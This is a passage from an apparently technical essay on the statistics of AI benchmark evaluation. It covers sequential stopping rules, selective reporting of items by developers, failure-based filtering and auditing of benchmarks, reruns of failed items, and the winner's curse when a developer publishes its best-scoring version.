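The ratio of starting to current probability at a given $M$ equals the probability of the data averaged over all values of $M$, divided by the data's probability at that $M$. At the true $M$, this ratio starts at 1, and its expected value after the next result always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The guarantee therefore holds even if the starting probabilities are poor, although the intervals are then wider.

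If a model has passed 70 of 100 items from a bank of 1,000, the method with equal starting probabilities gives an interval of 55% to 82% for bank accuracy. That is about 1.6 times as wide as a Wilson interval with the finite-bank correction, which runs from about 61% to 78% but is valid only if the evaluator had planned to run 100 items. The wider interval is valid whenever the evaluator stops, so testing may still need fewer items when the result is clear. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's example of an urn with 650 green and 350 red balls, 61 draws were enough to conclude that most of the balls were green.

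Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, add predictions and adaptive selection to this approach. They start from $\phi_t$, the unbiased estimate that Factorized Active Querying computes from each draw. That method's original interval is valid only for a fixed number of draws. One of their constructions tests each candidate accuracy $m$ with a betting game. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after each draw by $1+\lambda_t(\phi_t-m)$. She chooses the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the result of the draw. If $m$ is the true bank accuracy, she can't expect to gain, so she can reject $m$ once the money reaches 20 units.

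The stakes must be small enough that the money never becomes negative, so they must be very small when some items have tiny selection probabilities. If all items have equal chances, the largest positive stake against $m=0.7$ is 0.59. If some item has only a twentieth of that chance, the limit falls to 0.048, and evidence against wrong values of $m$ builds up much more slowly. In some experiments on synthetic data, choosing items with equal chances worked better than more elaborate rules.

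These intervals cover bank accuracy. *CELEUS* (2026) extends the method to generalized accuracy by splitting the permitted chance of error into two parts, one for the bank items that the evaluator has not run and one for the difference between the bank and the population.

### Bayesian stopping

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop software repeatedly updates a hierarchical Bayesian model and stops testing when the credible interval (97% by default) is narrow enough or has almost stopped narrowing. Pilditch, of the institute, tried it with a target width of 5 points on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. It reduced the number of runs by 57% to 97%. In the three pass-or-fail settings, the reduction was 59% to 84%, and the scores differed from the full run's by an average of 0.6 points.

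That comparison uses the same stored results for both scores, so it shows that the omitted runs would have changed the score little, but not that the full run was close to the truth. Ten attempts per item is also a generous baseline, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from leaner designs. In a separate simulation, nominal 94% intervals from the pass-or-fail model contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and stresses that the software guarantees the interval's width, but not how often it contains the true value.

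Such rules can stop testing before a rare event appears. A simpler version, which starts with all success rates equally likely and stops when the 97% interval is narrower than 5 points, would stop after 68 passes in a row. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 50% chance of passing that many. Optstop guards against missing rare *successes*. When the measured success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With this safeguard, the simpler version would stop only after 348 runs without a success, and the chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time would fall to 3%. The safeguard does not apply when the success rate is near 100%, so a safety evaluator should record the dangerous behaviour as the success.

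Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, choose which item to rerun. They mainly estimate how many items the model passes with a probability above some threshold. Each item has its own Beta distribution for its pass probability, and the greedy version of their method reruns the item whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about that count. With a threshold of 90% and a uniform starting distribution, an item with ten passes in ten attempts is worth running again because it still has only a 69% chance of being above the threshold, whereas an item with two passes in ten is almost certainly below it.

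On the agent benchmarks ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated text environment) and GAIA (questions that require web searches), the greedy method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than going through the items in turn. On MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers, it needed less than half as many. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it gave no significant gain at a threshold of 95%, because most items were near or above the threshold and needed many runs to settle. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54% to 84% of the runs. These savings measure how quickly the method approaches the answer from the full set of runs.

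The choice of target makes a large difference. On GAIA, a single run passed 17 of 27 questions (63%). Repeated runs put the average pass rate at about 54%, and the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was only six. That count is more useful to someone who needs a reliable agent, but it is not an estimate of bank accuracy, and the reported savings do not apply to estimating bank accuracy.

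### Should the stopping rule matter at all?

Suppose two evaluators each test the same model on 50 items and see five failures, the last at item 50. The first had planned to run 50 items, and the second to stop at the fifth failure. The unbiased estimate of the failure rate is 10% for the first evaluator and 8.2% for the second. Many statisticians find it absurd that the estimate should depend on what an evaluator would have done if the results had been different.

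Under the likelihood principle, all the evidence the data provide about $q$ is in the likelihood, which for both evaluators is proportional to $q^5(1-q)^{45}$. The stopping rule depends only on results that both have recorded, so it doesn't change how the likelihood depends on $q$, just as the item-selection rule doesn't in an adaptive test. With a uniform starting distribution, both get an average failure rate of $6/52$, or 11.5%. Pilditch relies on this argument, known as the stopping rule principle, and cites George Barnard's 1947 statement of it.

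The objection to letting evaluators choose when to stop is that they can use this freedom to mislead. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 70%, and its developer keeps testing until an entire 95% credible interval lies above 70%. With an unlimited budget, this is certain to happen eventually. If the developer uses a 95% confidence sequence instead, the chance of ever wrongly ruling out 70% is at most 5%, however long testing continues.

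Bayesians reply that a 95% credible interval contains the true success rate 95% of the time on average over models whose success rates follow the starting distribution, not for each possible success rate. This average holds under any stopping rule. The strength of the reply therefore depends on whether the starting distribution is believable. A uniform distribution gives a success rate below 10% the same probability as one above 90%, which few evaluators would believe about a model that a company is about to release.

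The Bayesian answer seems reasonable for a team deciding whether to spend more on its own tests, because nobody on the team gains from a misleading interval. But readers of a published score may not share the developer's starting distribution and can't see why testing stopped. A confidence sequence protects them without requiring them to trust the developer on either point. If the developer also publishes the stopping rule and the results in order, readers can calculate whichever estimate they prefer.

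## What if the developer decides which items count?

Suppose a developer announces that its model passes 75% of 500 items from a bank of 1,000. Nobody outside the company knows why those 500 counted. The developer may have drawn them at random, dropped items that crashed, or dropped items that the model had failed. Readers can't correct the score with inverse-probability weighting because they don't know the selection probabilities. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper about a daily test of language models, notes that developers often publish their own evaluations selectively and that outside researchers have reported lower scores than the developers did on some benchmarks. Differences in scaffolds and prompts can also cause such gaps, so the gaps don't prove that anyone picked favourable items.

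### The error on a chosen subset

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average over part of a population, however someone chose that part. Let $R_j$ be 1 if item $j$ counts towards the score and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f=n/N$ be the share of the bank that counts. Assume again that the model's result $z_j$ on an item never varies. The pass rate on the chosen items is then the bank average of $R_jz_j$ divided by $f$, so its error is

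$$\hat\theta-\theta=\frac1f\left[\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_jz_j-f\theta\right]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,z)}{f}.$$

The covariance is the correlation $\rho$ between being chosen and being passed, times the two standard deviations. These are $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ for $R$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$ for $z$. Therefore

$$\hat\theta-\theta=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma .$$

If the true rate in the opening example is 70%, then $f=0.5$, $\sigma=0.458$ and the error is 0.05, so the correlation is 0.11. In that case, the developer counted 375 of the 700 items the model passes (54%) and 125 of the 300 it fails (42%).

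In a simple random draw, the correlation $\rho$ is zero on average and its mean square is $1/(N-1)$, so its typical size for a bank of 10,000 items is 0.01. A developer's choices can make it larger. With $f=0.5$, $\rho$ reaches 0.05 if the developer counts 51.6% of the passing items and 46.2% of the failing ones.

To see how much information such a subset contains, set its squared error equal to the variance of a random sample of $m$ items, $\sigma^2/m$. This gives

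$$m=\frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2},$$

which is 400 for $f=0.5$ and $\rho=0.05$. With the finite-bank correction, the 5,000 chosen items are worth 385 random ones. The bank size does not appear in the formula, so half of a bank of a million items, chosen with the same correlation, would also be worth only about 400. The share chosen makes a large difference, as these figures for a correlation of 0.05 and a true rate of 70% show:

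| Items that count | Error | Random items with the same mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 10,000 | 10.0 points | 21 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 2.3 points | 385 |
| 477 of 500 | 0.5 points | 472 |

Meng developed the formula for large surveys. From a 2016 US election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate only as accurate as a random sample of about 400 would. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a similar pattern in 2024. The errors in Trump's share exceeded ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, but stayed within the usual range in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming.

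Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the chosen items alone, because $R_j$ is 1 for all of them. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) showed the effect of biased selection using PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users rated every response from a language model. They drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. When 5% of the responses were in the sample, the absolute value of the correlation was only 0.029. By Meng's formula, this gives an error of 0.13 standard deviations, which is larger than the standard error of a random sample of more than about 60 ratings. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the coverage of the nominal 95% intervals fell well below 95%.

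Kawano and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference does not solve the problem. Its correction term averages the prediction errors over the same chosen items, so Meng's formula applies to it with $z_j-a_j$ in place of $z_j$. Accurate predictions reduce the standard deviation and usually the bias, but we can't tell from the labelled items how much bias remains.

### Rao-Blackwellisation keeps the bias

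Rao-Blackwellisation reduces an estimator's variance without changing its expected value, so a biased estimator remains equally biased.

Suppose an analyst gets the developer's 500 items and runs a random 100 of them to save money. Across such samples, the pass rate averages 75% with a standard error of 3.9 points, and its root mean squared error as an estimate of the true 70% is 6.3 points. Averaging over every possible subsample of 100 would remove the sampling noise and give exactly 75%, which would reduce the root mean squared error to the 5 points that come from bias.

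The averaged estimate has a lower mean squared error but is more misleading. With 100 items, the analyst's 95% interval for the accuracy on the 500 extends about 8 points either side of her estimate and contains the true accuracy, 70%, about three quarters of the time. After the averaging, the interval is the single point 75%. If she instead treats the 500 as a random sample from the bank, her interval is 72.3% to 77.7%, which also excludes 70%.

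The other variance reductions have the same limit. Dropping repeated draws, averaging over the order of the draws and making ten attempts at each item all give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on the developer's 500 items. The pass rate can be the minimum-variance unbiased estimator of that accuracy, but a reader who wants the model's accuracy on the whole bank also needs information about the other 500 items.

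### Bounds that assume nothing about the omitted items

Without any information about how the developer chose, a reader can still work out the lowest and highest possible scores on the whole bank. The model may have failed every omitted item or passed every one:

$$f\,\hat\theta\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;f\,\hat\theta+(1-f).$$

The width of this interval is $1-f$, the share of items omitted. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that bounds of this kind are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval is certain to contain the true value without more data or assumptions. If a model scores 75% on half of a bank, the bounds are 37.5% and 87.5%, which are too far apart to be useful. The bounds can be quite informative when the developer omits only a few items.

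In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave the model's score on SWE-bench Verified as 74.9%, with 23 of the 500 tasks omitted. OpenAI explained that the solutions to these tasks did not reliably pass on its infrastructure, and it listed all 23 by name. No whole number of passes out of 477 gives 74.9%, since 357 gives 74.8% and 358 gives 75.1%, so the score is probably an average over several runs. The bounds for all 500 tasks are

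$$\frac{477\times0.749}{500}=71.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{477\times0.749+23}{500}=76.1\%.$$

These bounds allow for the missing tasks but not for the randomness of the model's answers, which adds its own margin of error.

The omission could not have reversed the main comparison in the announcement. OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 69.1% on the same tasks, 5.8 points below GPT‑5. Even if GPT‑5 had failed all 23 omitted tasks and o3 had passed them all, GPT‑5 would still have scored 0.9 points higher on the full set.

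Comparing scores from different sets of tasks is riskier. In *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (September 2025), OpenAI announced that it had fixed the problem and now reported on all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives the new scores as 72.8% for GPT‑5 and 74.5% for GPT‑5-Codex, a version trained further for programming. A reader who compared GPT‑5-Codex's 74.5% with GPT‑5's 74.9% from August would have concluded that the new model was slightly worse, although it scored 1.7 points higher on the full set.

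GPT‑5's score was 2.1 points lower in September than in August. If the 23 added tasks caused the whole drop, the model passed about seven of them, or 29%. But the two scores may come from different runs or prompts. For the August test, OpenAI gave GPT‑5 a short prompt that stressed checking its solutions. Chance could also explain the gap. If success probabilities follow the Beta distribution that Wang found, the difference between two single runs of the same model on about 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points.

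Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers should report such bounds more often. He distinguishes statistical imprecision from identification problems, which remain even if the sample grows without limit. Many researchers prefer a single number, but producing one often requires assumptions they can't defend. Bounds based on weak assumptions are less exact, but they are acceptable to people who disagree about stronger ones.

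A reader can also add assumptions one at a time and see how each changes the limits. If she assumes that the 23 omitted tasks are no easier for GPT‑5 than the other 477, the upper limit falls from 76.1% to 74.9%. The assumption seems plausible but not certain, since a task that is hard to run may still be easy to solve.

### Honest reasons for leaving items out

Some omissions are unavoidable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes an independent evaluation on 484 of the 500 tasks. The other 16 don't run reliably on Epoch's infrastructure, typically because their tests need network access or because a repository version conflicts with the software the task specifies. Epoch says such omissions are fairly common and notes that Anthropic reported on 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the problems and used all 500 for later models.

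Epoch also checked how much the omission matters. Leaving out the 16 tasks could raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if the model failed all 16 and passed all the others. Results on a public leaderboard suggest a much smaller effect. GPT‑5 Mini scored 59.9% there on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16, so it must have passed about ten of them. For 11 of the 16, at least one earlier leaderboard run had found a solution. This is good evidence that the omission barely changes GPT‑5 Mini's score, but another model could do worse on these tasks.

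Even when tasks are dropped for an honest reason, which tasks count can still be correlated with whether the model passes them. Tasks with unusual software requirements, for example, may also be unusually hard, even if the person who removes them never looks at the model's results. Bias is more likely if the reason depends on what the model did. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and runs out of memory on the other ten. If the evaluator drops those ten as technical faults, the pass rate rises from 70% to 78%. That is reasonable if the test machine caused the crashes, although the evaluator should rerun the tasks if she can. If the agent used up the memory by repeating the same search, the crashes are failures, and users with similar machines would see them too.

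Even a score on every item in a benchmark covers only the items its curators kept. Epoch AI calls SWE-bench Verified a somewhat biased subset of real programming because its curators selected clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions. Removing items that earlier models failed is a related problem that affects the target differently. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company has since stopped using the benchmark.

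### Published rules and items fixed in advance

A developer should at least publish the size of the bank, the rule for leaving items out and a list of the omitted items. Readers can then calculate the bounds, and an outside evaluator can test the model on the omitted items. If the rule depends only on recorded properties of the items, readers may also be able to correct the score.

Suppose the bank of 1,000 has equal numbers of arithmetic and coding items, and the model passes 90% of the arithmetic and 50% of the coding. A developer who counts 312 arithmetic and 188 coding items will report about 75%. If the choice of items within each topic did not depend on the results, weighting the topics equally brings the estimate back to about 70%. But if the developer counted 250 items from each topic and favoured those the model had passed, so that the pass rates were 93% and 57%, equal weights would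 still give 75%.

Fixing the items before the test prevents this second kind of selection. To prove that it fixed them without revealing them, the developer can publish a hash before the test, which is a short code computed from the file that lists the items. Changing the file would change the code, so anyone who later sees the list can check that it is the original. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for evaluation reports, includes a question about whether an evaluation used such hashes. Other questions cover whether the developer ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and how the report deals with "file-drawer" risks, meaning evaluations that never get published.

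Fixing the list in advance keeps the choice of items from depending on the results of the announced test. It does not make the items representative, since the developer can fill the list with items that an earlier version of the model passed. The developer could also publish hashes of several lists and later reveal only the most favourable one, unless someone outside the company keeps a record of all of them.

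Publishing everything about a test of dangerous capabilities may be unsafe. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers vary considerably in how they report tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It proposes that developers publicly register in advance an indicative set of results that could signal a substantial increase in risk. If they can't publish a test's details, they would share them in full with an independent third party.

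### Random draws by an outside evaluator

If an outside evaluator draws the items at random, the selection probabilities are known again. The pass rate is then an unbiased estimate of bank accuracy, and the standard errors and theorems for random samples apply. Kawano and colleagues recommend random sampling for AI evaluation in general. In the opening example, a random sample of about 78 items would give the same mean squared error as the developer's 500. The evaluator should draw the items after the developer has finished the model, so that the developer can't train it on them. She also needs to count every item she draws. If 5% of them don't run, the bounds that allow for the missing results are 5 percentage points wide.

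The developer's results can still be useful if the evaluator trusts the individual records. She can accept the 75% on the first 500 items and draw her own sample only from the 500 that the developer omitted. With $\bar z_{\text{om}}$ as the pass rate in that sample, her estimate is

$$\hat\theta=f\times0.75+(1-f)\,\bar z_{\text{om}} .$$

The model's true pass rate on the omitted items is 65%, so this estimate averages $0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.65=70\%$. With 100 new runs, its standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 4.35 points for 100 runs drawn from the whole bank. Sampling only the omitted items is also better for detecting a biased selection. If the evaluator tests at the 5% significance level whether her sample is consistent with the reported 75%, she has about a 21% chance of detecting the discrepancy with 100 runs from the whole bank and about a 72% chance with 100 runs from the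 omitted items. When a developer has omitted only 23 items, the evaluator can run them all.

### Sequestered banks

A developer may have trained on every item in a public bank, and drawing test items at random doesn't prevent this. A sequestered bank, which an outside organization keeps secret, also addresses this problem. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation program (AITE) for this purpose. NIST (2026) describes its role as a neutral third party. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset with a task to perform on it, and developers submit models for NIST to test. NIST will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

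In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation Program, a model's developer neither chooses the items nor sees them before the test. The program is still small, having started with three tests and results from one model, but NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the first three tests involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

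These tests are not a random sample of what people use AI for. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests to the program. NIST warns in its *FAQs* not to expect results to carry over to new data and tasks while the collection is small. AITE therefore gives trustworthy estimates of bank accuracy on its own tests but provides little evidence about deployment success rates.

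Participation is also voluntary, so developers can still choose which models to submit. A developer that expects a poor score can submit nothing, and one with many versions of a model can submit the version that did best in its own tests.

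## What if earlier failures decide which items are kept or corrected?

A model's failures often determine what happens to an item. Curators who want a hard benchmark keep the questions that current models fail. Auditors look for wrong answer keys among the failures, and evaluators rerun a failed task in case a server fault caused the failure. These practices are reasonable, but they can change a score even when the model stays the same.

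### Keeping the items that models failed

Suppose a model's chances of passing, $p$, are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a pool of candidate items, so that it passes 50% on average. A curator runs every item once and keeps the failures. An item stays with probability $1-p$, so the model's average success on new attempts at the kept items is

$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]}=\frac{1/6}{1/2}=\frac13 .$$

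The score has dropped from 50% to 33% with no change in ability. If $p$ is an item's chance of a pass and $\theta$ is the average of $p$ over the pool, the retest rate is $\theta-\operatorname{Var}(p)/(1-\theta)$. If every item has the same chance of a pass, the filter has no effect, because luck alone decided which items failed. Under the Beta distribution that Wang found to fit, the filter halves the score.

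The 33% is also higher than the 0% the model scored on the same items during screening. This increase is regression to the mean, because some of the screening failures were bad luck that didn't repeat. A reader who compared the two scores would mistake the increase for progress.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used a filter of this kind to build *Humanity's Last Exam*, a bank of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. They tested each question on several leading models. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed it. For multiple-choice questions, an appendix allows one model to answer correctly, while the main text requires the models to do worse than random guessing on average. After more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

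The screening models scored above zero on the finished bank, with GPT-4o at 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 4.6% and o1 at 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The looser rule for multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the bank, and the reviewers' later changes to the wording may also have contributed.

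A filter also affects comparisons between models. If a second model passes item $j$ with probability $r_j$ and averages $\theta_r$ over the pool, its average on the kept items is $\theta_r-\operatorname{Cov}(p,r)/(1-\theta)$. The drop is larger when the two models tend to pass the same items. Suppose both models average 50% on the whole pool, with pass probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between them. The second model then averages 42% on the kept items and the filtering model 33%.

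Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of removing items that are easy for one model. They used 18 language models, including BERT and RoBERTa. Their filter trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items, removed the items the classifiers reliably got right, and repeated the process. They applied it to four datasets, using each model's representations in turn.

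Filtering with stronger models generally produced lower scores. On MNLI, which asks how two sentences are logically related, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set, but all scored between 35% and 45% after the strongest filter. The ranking of the models also changed from filter to filter. Phang and colleagues point out that noise would cause some of these changes, since a few items can change a model's rank when scores are that close. But noise can't easily explain why models almost always fell several places, and never rose, when scored on items they had filtered themselves.

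*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) provides more recent evidence on a narrower question. To get legal multiple-choice questions that a model can't answer from the options alone, its curators filtered the items until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% with the question hidden. Most other models also got almost no help from the options, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. The filter seemed to lower scores more for models whose guesses resembled Haiku's, but this pattern rests on 12 data points and depends heavily on one of them.

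Keeping only the items a model fails also raises the share with wrong answer keys. If 2% of candidate items have a wrong key and a model passes 80% of the others, wrong keys make up about 9% of the items it fails. In Phang and colleagues' experiment, stronger filters selected items on which human annotators agreed less, although it was unclear whether those items were hard, ambiguous or mislabeled.

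The pass rate on a filtered bank is still an unbiased estimate of accuracy on that bank, but no weighting of the kept items can recover accuracy on the original pool. Each kept item would need a weight of $1/(1-p_j)$, which depends on the pass probability $p_j$ that the evaluator is trying to estimate. Items that the model always passes never enter the bank, so no weight can account for them.

A curator can avoid this problem by also keeping each passed item with a small known probability. Suppose she starts with 1,000 candidates from the evenly spread pool and keeps all 500 failures and a random tenth of the 500 passes. On a retest, the model passes about 167 of the failures and 33 of the 50 earlier passes, which is 36% of the bank. Giving each earlier pass a weight of 10 restores the original average:

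$$\frac{167+10\times33.3}{1000}=50\% .$$

This requires a record of each kept item's screening result and its probability of being kept. There is no such record when contributors are rewarded for hard items but no fixed rule decides which items are kept. Contributors to *QuArch* (2025), a set of computer-architecture questions, can test a draft on four models and earn more points if more models fail it. Nobody can calculate how much this lowers an easy question's chance of entering the set.

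### Auditing the items that models failed

A wrong answer key or a faulty test usually makes correct answers count as failures, so auditors with limited time often look at failures first. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, out of 500 in the benchmark, that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every issue they flagged.

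The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one particular implementation. One such test required a function name that wasn't in the task description. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other flaws.

So at least 16% of the 500 tasks are flawed. OpenAI reports no audit of the other 362, and the 59.4% rate can't be assumed to apply to them. This does little to weaken OpenAI's conclusion that it should stop using the benchmark, but it would matter more to someone who used the audit to recalculate scores.

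Suppose a hypothetical model passes 400 of 500 items. An auditor checks only the 100 failures, finds 82 flawed items and drops them. The score rises from 80% to $400/418$, or about 96%. This is the pass rate on sound items only if none of the 400 passes came from a flawed item. If $F$ of them did, the correct figure is $(400-F)/(418-F)$:

| Flawed share of the passed items | Pass rate on sound items |
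|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7% |
| 25% | 94.3% |
| 50% | 91.7% |
| 82%, the same as among the failures | 80.0% |

In the last row, the flaws are unrelated to passing or failing, and the rise to 96% comes entirely from auditing only the failures. For flaws that cause failures, the upper rows are more plausible, and in those rows the failures-only figure is only slightly too high. But models sometimes pass flawed items. OpenAI found that its later model GPT‑5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and took this as a sign that the model had seen information about them in training.

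The bias can be larger if the auditor regrades answers instead of dropping items. Suppose 60 of the 100 failures turn out to be correct solutions that the tests rejected. Correcting only those gives 460 passes, or 92%. The auditor then checks a random 100 of the 400 passes and finds ten wrong solutions that the tests accepted. Each sampled pass stands for four, so she estimates 40 wrong passes in total, and the corrected score is

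$$\frac{400+60-40}{500}=84\% .$$

This is an unbiased estimate of the score after a full regrading, because she checks every failure and each pass with a known probability of one quarter. Its standard error is about 2 points. If she drops flawed items instead, the same sample gives an unbiased estimate of $F$, and the pass rate has only a small bias. She needs to have kept the model's answers, her verdict on each one, and a record of how she drew the sample. If she audits no passes, she cannot correct the score by weighting.

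An auditor can also choose items to review without relying on one model's failures. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the answer patterns of many models to flag items that are probably mislabeled. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, about 4%. This helps find candidates for human review, but it may miss a wrong answer key if strong models tend to make the same mistake.

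### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above a threshold, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that verifying only positive results makes a test's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) look too high and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) look too low.

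Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for verification bias in 1983. According to *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, it uses the share of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients have it. With a single test, the correction makes this estimate separately for patients who tested positive and those who tested negative.

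Suppose 100 of 1,000 men test positive, and biopsies of all 100 find 40 cancers. Doctors also biopsy a random 90 of the 900 men who tested negative, and find three cancers. Among the men biopsied, the test detected 40 of 43 cancers, a sensitivity of 93%. But three cancers in 90 men suggest 30 in all 900, so the corrected sensitivity is $40/70$, or 57%. In a benchmark audit, a failed item corresponds to a positive test and a flawed item to a cancer.

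The correction assumes that, among men with the same test result, the choice of whom to biopsy is unrelated to who has cancer. Random selection guarantees this, but the estimate can still be imprecise. If 3 men in a sample of 90 have cancer, the number among all 900 could be anywhere from about 6 to 85, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 32% to 87%. The simulation study that gave the PSA example found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives. A benchmark auditor who finds only three flawed items in a sample of passes will have the same difficulty.

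Auditors should also review passes and failures by the same standard. If six engineers review each failure but a language model checks the passes, a difference in flaw rates may come from the reviewers. Medical research suggests that published studies often overlook such problems. One review cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

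### FrontierMath's second version

Epoch AI took a broader approach with FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the 12 June version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed similar.

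Epoch describes this as a review of the benchmark's four tiers and doesn't mention choosing problems because models had failed them. If the review covered every problem with equal care, the new scores need no weighting. Correcting wrong keys tends to raise scores even when the review is unbiased, because a correct answer is marked wrong under a wrong key and a wrong answer passes only if it happens to match that key. The rise in scores is therefore not evidence of a biased review. Epoch also corrected most of the faulty problems instead of removing them, so the mix of problems hardly changed.

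The AI's part in the review could still have introduced some bias. If it flagged problems because its own answer differed from the key, it would have missed errors it shared with the problem's author. Having people check a random sample of the unflagged problems would show how common such errors are.

### Rerunning only the failures

If an evaluator reruns each failed item once and counts a pass on either attempt, an item's chance of passing changes from $p$ to

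$$p+(1-p)p=1-(1-p)^2 ,$$

which is pass@2. When the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average score rises from 50% to 67%. The model passes half the items on the first attempt and a third of the rest on the second, which is the same retest rate of one third as in the filtered bank. The increase equals the average of $p(1-p)$, so inconsistent models benefit most.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems from the original version of the benchmark. The model solved six problems (13%) in its web app and six on Epoch's software, but not the same six. It solved eight (17%) in at least one run, which Epoch correctly labeled pass@2. If Epoch had rerun only the 42 failures from one run and reported the combined result as a plain pass rate, the model would have appeared to solve a third more problems than it did in either run.

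Some failures should be rerun. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing each item, but server faults, unrelated to the item or the model's answer, ruin 10% of the runs, which are then recorded as failures. The observed pass rate is 54%. Rerunning only the ruined runs until they finish without a fault brings it back to 60%. Rerunning every failure once, in case a fault caused it, raises it to 79%. The evaluator therefore needs a record of faults that doesn't depend on whether the model passed.

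If she has no such record, she can repeat the whole test. When GPT-5.2 Pro ran into timeouts on Epoch's software, Epoch evaluated it by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 15 of 48 problems (31%) in that run, and separately that 17 had ever been solved by any model.

An evaluator who has recorded the first result on every item can remove the effect of reruns by using only those results. Rerunning failures is a stopping rule for each item, and counting the orders of passes and failures that the rule allows shows that the first result is the minimum-variance unbiased estimate of $p$, so the reruns add nothing to it. The share of each item's attempts that passed is still a biased estimate, averaging 58% instead of 50% in the evenly spread example.

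If a developer publishes only the combined score, no weighting can recover the first-attempt pass rate. A combined score of 67% could come from a first-attempt rate of 42%, if every item has the same chance of passing, or of 67%, if no rerun succeeds. The developer can remove this uncertainty by reporting how many items passed on the rerun, so that readers can subtract them.

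## Can the score of the best-scoring version be made unbiased?

Before a release, a developer usually tests several versions of a model, which may differ in training, prompt or scaffold, and publishes the best score. That score tends to be too high, even if every test was fair and counted every item, because the top-scoring version usually did well partly by luck. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse.

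Suppose ten versions all truly pass 70% of tasks, and the developer scores each on its own random sample of 500 items. Each score is unbiased and has a standard error of 2.05 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages 73.2%, about 3 points too high. With 27 equally good versions, it would average 4.1 points too high. Using four times as many items would halve both biases.

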